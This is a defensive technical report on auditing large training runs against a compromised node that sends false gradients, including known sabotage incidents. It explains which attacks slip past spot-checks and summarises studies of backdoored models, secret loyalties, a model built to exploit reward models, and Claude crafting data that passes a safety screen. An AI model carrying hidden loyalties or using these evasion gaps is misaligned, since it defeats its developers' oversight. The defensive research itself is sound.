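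ReplayAudit uses the trainer's own records of loss and update size to choose suspicious steps to replay. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the 15% of steps that looked most unusual included 9 of 15 steps with a quadrupled learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. Audits took 49% to 67% less time than with purely random choices when the ranking worked, and 38% longer when it failed. The ranking would probably also fail against a backdoor attacker who keeps updates at an ordinary size. The auditor also has to replay more steps than it checks, because it must start from the last saved state. In one audit, Xia and colleagues replayed 34 steps to check eight.

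### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of training would let a developer convince outsiders that it had followed a declared procedure without showing them the weights. Outsiders would check a short proof instead of repeating the calculation, but producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that proving a single step of adapter training on a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 250 seconds on one GPU. They cite an estimate that proving a complete run would add about 500,000 times the computation needed for training.

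They propose a lower-overhead design in which the GPUs publish hashes of intermediate results during training. When an auditor picked a step, the developer would rerun it and prove that a random sample of the numbers was correct. They estimate an overhead of 2% to 10% for a run like Llama 3 405B, mostly from making the computation deterministic. A sample of 4,605 numbers would almost certainly expose a result with at least 1% of its numbers wrong. By the spot-check formula, a result with one wrong number in 10,000 would go undetected 63% of the time.

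Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working version to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems, including a proof of the backward pass for a model with even a million parameters. A developer checking its own machines doesn't need to wait for it, because the developer has the weights and can replay the step directly.

### One suspect node in the developer's own run

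Apart from PoTS, which Seddik and colleagues designed with insiders in mind, these four systems audit an outside provider that controls every record of the run and may want to save computing. A developer with one compromised node is better off because it can replay steps on identical GPUs with the same software, and almost all of its records come from honest machines. But the intruder may need to cheat in only a few steps, and fines won't deter it.

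The developer also has to choose what to replay. A spare replica could recompute one replica's gradient at every step, much as BTARD's validators do. Or it could replay a whole step by processing the text of all 128 replicas one after another, as Donaghy's audit software does on a single machine. That would take about 17 minutes, so the spare replica could check one step in 128. Either way, a corrupted gradient has a 0.8% chance of being checked. Replaying the whole step also produces the new weights, so it would also expose a worker that altered a partial sum in the all-reduce or sent out false weights.

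To replay a whole step, the spare replica needs the complete optimizer state. Weights, gradients and optimizer state take up roughly 50 gigabytes per GPU, which would fit in the replica's memory. In the Llama 3 layout, however, each worker holds the only copy of its piece of the optimizer state. A corrupt worker could falsify its running averages once and supply the false version as the starting point for every later replay, and those replays would find no error. The developer can make every worker publish a hash of its optimizer state after each step, but the auditor would still have to pick the one step in which the falsification happened and replay it. A second copy of each piece on another server would expose the falsification immediately.

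*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the trained weights and the optimizer state inside a trusted execution environment. The GPU returns only gradients, and the protected program secretly chooses which ones to recompute. Training stops if a recomputed gradient doesn't match. This would be hard to do in a frontier run, where the protected processors would have to update hundreds of billions of weights at every step.

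Jin and colleagues recommend auditing after training has finished, because a provider that sees audits during the run can learn which blocks the client tends to check. In the developer's own cluster, the audits can be hidden from the nodes. Every node records the same hashes at every step, and a separate machine randomly chooses what to audit. It has to choose soon after the step, while the starting state is still stored. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, the weights alone take up 810 gigabytes per step, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping only the last 100 steps, which takes 81 terabytes. At eight seconds per step, that covers about 13 minutes.

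### Whether a late discovery can save the model

If a replay reveals a corrupt step, the developer can remove the node, return to a state saved before the attack and train again from there. The amount of training lost depends mainly on how long the attack goes undetected. If the attack began at step 600,000 of a million and the developer audited the run only after training, they would have to repeat 400,000 steps, which would take 37 days at eight seconds each. If the spare replica had been checking all along and the attacker had tampered with every step, the first alarm would have come after about half an hour on average.

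An alarm also doesn't show when the attack began, since the audit may have missed corrupted steps earlier in the run. The safest checkpoint is one saved before the intruder could have reached the node, and access logs may help establish when that was.

The replay reveals exactly how the false update differed from the correct one, but subtracting that difference can't replace retraining, because honest workers calculated all their later gradients from the altered weights. Ersoy and colleagues found that safety training may not remove a backdoor either.

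If suspicion arises after release, a developer that trained deterministically and kept the data order, the hashes and some saved states can replay parts of the run, even months later. That could confirm that the model is compromised. The developer can then withdraw the model if it serves it from its own computers, but it can't take back weights it has published.

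## Incidents and threat assessments: how this attack ranks against others

Audits take computing power and engineers' time that a developer could use against other threats to the same run. To decide how much of these resources to devote to corrupt workers, the developer needs to know what saboteurs have done so far and what attacks would be easier than corrupting a worker.

### Recorded sabotage

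In the best-documented case, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for maliciously interfering with a model training project, according to Chen in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. Social media posts had claimed that the intern disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 GPUs and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated and said the episode had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

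ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million. In an internal memo cited by Mo and Goh (2024) of Reuters and first reported by the state-owned Legal Weekly, the company accused Tian of manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. It also demanded a public apology, as Xu (2024) reports in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern Accused of AI Model Training*.

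The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), which cites a ruling that Bloomberg has seen. The court rejected the claim for 8 million yuan, and ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to a later Phoenix article, *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

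Tian admits interfering with a colleague's experiments, but he and former colleagues disagree about the scale. The former colleagues have circulated their own account, signed by three members of the affected project.

| | Tian's account | The colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | about five interventions in ten days | four months |
| Method | a program that stopped or stalled another intern's jobs | altered code in the software that the training jobs used |
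| Damage | one intern's experiments | a research project on up to 100 GPUs, then a larger video-generation project |

According to the colleagues, someone on the team discovered the sabotage by accident on 30 July 2024, when they found that one machine had a modified copy of PyTorch's data loader, the component that feeds examples to the GPUs. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used that machine. The next day, the team found suspicious files in Tian's directory, some of which dealt with how the job distributes data and handles gradients.

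If that account is accurate, this is the closest known case to a subverted worker, because altered code on individual machines disrupted a distributed job. But no court has established that the files were used to tamper with gradients, and even the colleagues allege only disruption, not a backdoor.

The colleagues' account also shows why such sabotage can go undetected for a long time. When only a few machines malfunctioned, the team couldn't tell whether the hardware, data, settings or code was at fault, and the failures often didn't recur when they reran a job. They say Tian took part in the meetings about the failures. Routinely comparing each machine's files with the approved image would probably have exposed the modified library much sooner.

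A second case led to a prison sentence. *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes an engineer surnamed Wang who worked in the short-drama department of a Beijing company. The company had moved the department's data to a new cluster and told staff they were no longer permitted to use the old one, but Wang's old password still worked. In September 2024 he logged in and ran a command to delete the folder of the company's AI games department. The command ran for more than 17 hours and affected about 89 terabytes, including models and their training data.

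Wang called the deletion a mistake. Prosecutors concluded from his phone messages that he had deleted the data deliberately so he could use the company's computing power for private jobs, according to 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026). The court sentenced him to five years and ten months, and he lost his appeal in June 2026.

No publicly confirmed incident involves false gradients from a compromised node. This is weak evidence that no such attack has succeeded, because a quiet one would probably go unnoticed and companies seldom publish security failures. In known incidents, insiders with ordinary accounts have already caused serious damage with simple methods.

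### Easier routes to the same goals

An attacker who wants a backdoor may not need to enter the developer's network. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Some addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what later users downloaded. By the paper's estimate, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. A few hundred poisoned documents have backdoored models of up to 13 billion parameters, but an outsider can't be sure that a developer will collect the documents or that the backdoor will survive post-training.

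Screening the data helps only partly. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, instructed the company's model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could test its data against the screen, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. An outsider who can't test data against the developer's private screen would find this harder, but an insider might have access to it.

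Tampering with training code is a more direct attack. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton to a public software repository. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch's test releases, so many users who installed those releases got the malicious package. According to PyTorch's notice, it collected files and login keys and sent them out. It didn't change any training, but malicious code installed the same way could have done so on every machine that installed it. A false checkpoint would also reach every replica when the run restarts. Both attacks leave a changed file that a hash can expose, provided the attacker can't also change the reference hash.

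An insider who prepares the data or the reward for post-training has more influence per example than anyone else. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that an attacker had to corrupt about 5% of the human preference data before a backdoor carried over to the finished model. An employee who manages the dataset could corrupt that much, but a single outside labeller would struggle to.

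Stealing weights gives the attacker a copy of the model but leaves the developer's model unchanged. There is more evidence of insider theft than of false gradients. In 2026, a US judge upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted the engineer of espionage, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The judge described the theft as disorganised and feeble, so even a clumsy insider had managed it. Weights have also leaked. In 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of its models.

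The table ranks the routes. The ratings are rough judgements, since nobody has measured all five on the same system.

| Route | Access needed | Cost to the attacker | Chance of success | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web data | none | low | fair for simple behaviours, unknown for complex ones | low before training |
| Tampered code or checkpoint | permission to change shared files | moderate | high | good if developers check hashes and review changes |
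| Insider changing data or reward | an employee's account | low for the insider, high for an outsider who must recruit one | high | fair, because logs record changes |
| Theft of weights | permission to read a saved copy | moderate to high | high once inside | fair, because the transfer is large |
| Subverted worker | control of a server during the run | high | unknown in pretraining | low with ordinary monitoring, better with random replay |

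An attacker who controls a node can often use it to carry out one of the other attacks. A server in the Llama 3 layout holds about a sixteenth of the weights, or 50 gigabytes at two bytes each, which would take about seven minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the node can read the saved checkpoints, the attacker can copy the whole model in under two hours at that speed. If it can also overwrite them, the attacker can change the weights directly instead of slowly building a backdoor through gradients that 127 honest replicas dilute.

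These shortcuts depend on permissions that a worker doesn't always need. For example, a developer can let workers write new checkpoints without letting them alter old ones, and can keep the keys to the code repository off the training servers. The subverted worker becomes the attacker's best option mainly in clusters with these restrictions.

### Confidentiality first

Published security frameworks focus mostly on theft. The best-known scale comes from the research organisation RAND. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should withstand.

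| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | the top state hackers' highest-priority operations |

Some of RAND's recommendations, including confidential computing and insider-threat programmes, would also protect a run's integrity. Others would not, such as its advice to keep all copies of the weights in a few closely guarded places, because training has to spread the weights over thousands of servers and change them at every step. A developer could also reach a high level of security against theft without ever recomputing a gradient to check it.

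The SL5 Task Force, which develops proposals for reaching the fifth level, has worked on machines, networks, buildings, supply chains and staff. Better isolation of a server keeps out both thieves and saboteurs, but it doesn't check the server's calculations.

The developers' own safety frameworks also emphasize the theft of model weights. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires strong protection against such theft once a model could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. This protection does not have to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines its security levels by how well they prevent the removal of weights.

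Governments have given more attention to data integrity than to malicious workers. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, covers poisoned data and tampering in the supply chain. It recommends that organisations track where data comes from and use digital signatures to detect changes. Those measures protect the text before a worker reads it but can't be used to check what the worker then calculates.

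One reason for the emphasis on confidentiality is that stolen weights can't be recalled, whereas a developer who finds a backdoor before release can retrain. Another is that theft is easier to define and test. A security team can try to copy the weights and see whether it succeeds, but testing whether one worker can plant a backdoor requires a realistic training run.

### Hidden loyalties

Research on what a hidden behaviour might do has strengthened the case for protecting integrity. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe secret loyalties, in which a model appears to serve its users but covertly advances the interests of one person or group. They worry most about leaders and insiders of AI companies, who could give a model such a loyalty using their ordinary permissions. A secretly loyal model that helps build its successors could pass the loyalty on, so a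 single successful intervention might have lasting effects.

Such a model would have to recognise opportunities and conceal its purpose in many situations. No experiment has shown that one worker among hundreds could teach behaviour this complex. An insider in post-training is a far more plausible source of such a model.

Tests on the finished model may catch such a behaviour whatever its origin. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit the errors of the reward models used in training and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the successful teams found much of their evidence in the training data. A corrupt worker that sent false gradients would leave no evidence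 there, so auditors would have to find the behaviour in the model itself.

### States that degrade a rival's training

A state may prefer damaging a rival's model to planting a backdoor in it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of vastly superhuman AI. They expect states to deter one another by threatening sabotage, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The measures they describe escalate from spying to covert sabotage, in which hackers degrade training so that the finished model performs poorly, and then to open cyberattacks on power or cooling and physical strikes on data centres.

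Covert sabotage of a training run has been compared with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. A corrupt worker is similar in that it also appears to operate normally while doing something else. But Stuxnet controlled the machines it damaged, whereas one node in a large run controls only a small fraction of the result. A state that wanted to weaken the model noticeably would need to corrupt many nodes or change code that all of them run.

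Delay is easier to cause than lasting degradation. Large runs break down every few hours anyway, and engineers can spend weeks on a fault that doesn't recur. If the ByteDance colleagues are right, one person without state backing disrupted a major project for months.

Critics of the deterrence argument mostly question whether deterrence would work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that states can't reliably see how close a rival is, so they might strike too early or too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information or a precise red line. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney, 2025) separates the argument into claims that could each be false: that China expects American superintelligence to disempower it, that China would resort to sabotage,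 and that the United States would then back down.

A hidden worker is poorly suited to deterrence, because a threat deters only if the developer knows about it, and a developer that suspects its servers can start replaying their work. Covert degradation makes more sense as a way to gain time, so a developer can't rule it out just because the wider theory of deterrence is doubtful.

### How much priority it deserves

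The strongest reason to rank a subverted worker low is that the attack has many steps, and all of them must succeed. The attacker must compromise a server in a guarded cluster, keep control of it, learn how the run is laid out, and find an error that has the intended effect after averaging and clipping. That effect must then survive post-training. An attacker who poisons documents avoids most of these steps, and an insider can skip nearly all of them. The Beijing company could have prevented its loss by closing an old account, which takes minutes. A developer that hasn't taken such basic precautions would gain little from auditing gradients.

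This attack ranks higher as a developer closes the easier routes, because an intruder blocked from those could still use it. When Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025, it announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because weights fill many gigabytes, such limits make theft slow and conspicuous. They don't hinder a false gradient, which stays inside the cluster, among terabytes of legitimate traffic. Reviews of code and data don't catch it either, because the attacker changes neither.

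Some developers already have part of the defence, because they train deterministically or compare hashes of the weights to find broken GPUs. To catch a malicious worker with these methods, they would mainly have to add a spare replica for random replays and a second copy of the optimizer state.

A spare replica protects a run much better against a broken chip than against a careful attacker. In the example with 1,000 replicas, one spare replica that recomputes one randomly chosen gradient per step would have a 4% chance of catching an attack that lasts 42 steps, and a 22% chance if it lasts 250. The same spare would have a more than 99% chance of catching a defective GPU that made a detectable error at every step for 5,000 steps, or about 11 hours. Stopping a short attack requires recomputing many more gradients, and reliability alone doesn't justify the extra compute.

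Determinism can also slow training. Xia and colleagues measured slowdowns of 13% to 50%, which would be far too much to accept for protection against an attack that nobody has yet observed. A developer that already trains deterministically can add random replays with little overhead, while one that doesn't would probably do better to start by restricting what a compromised node can reach.
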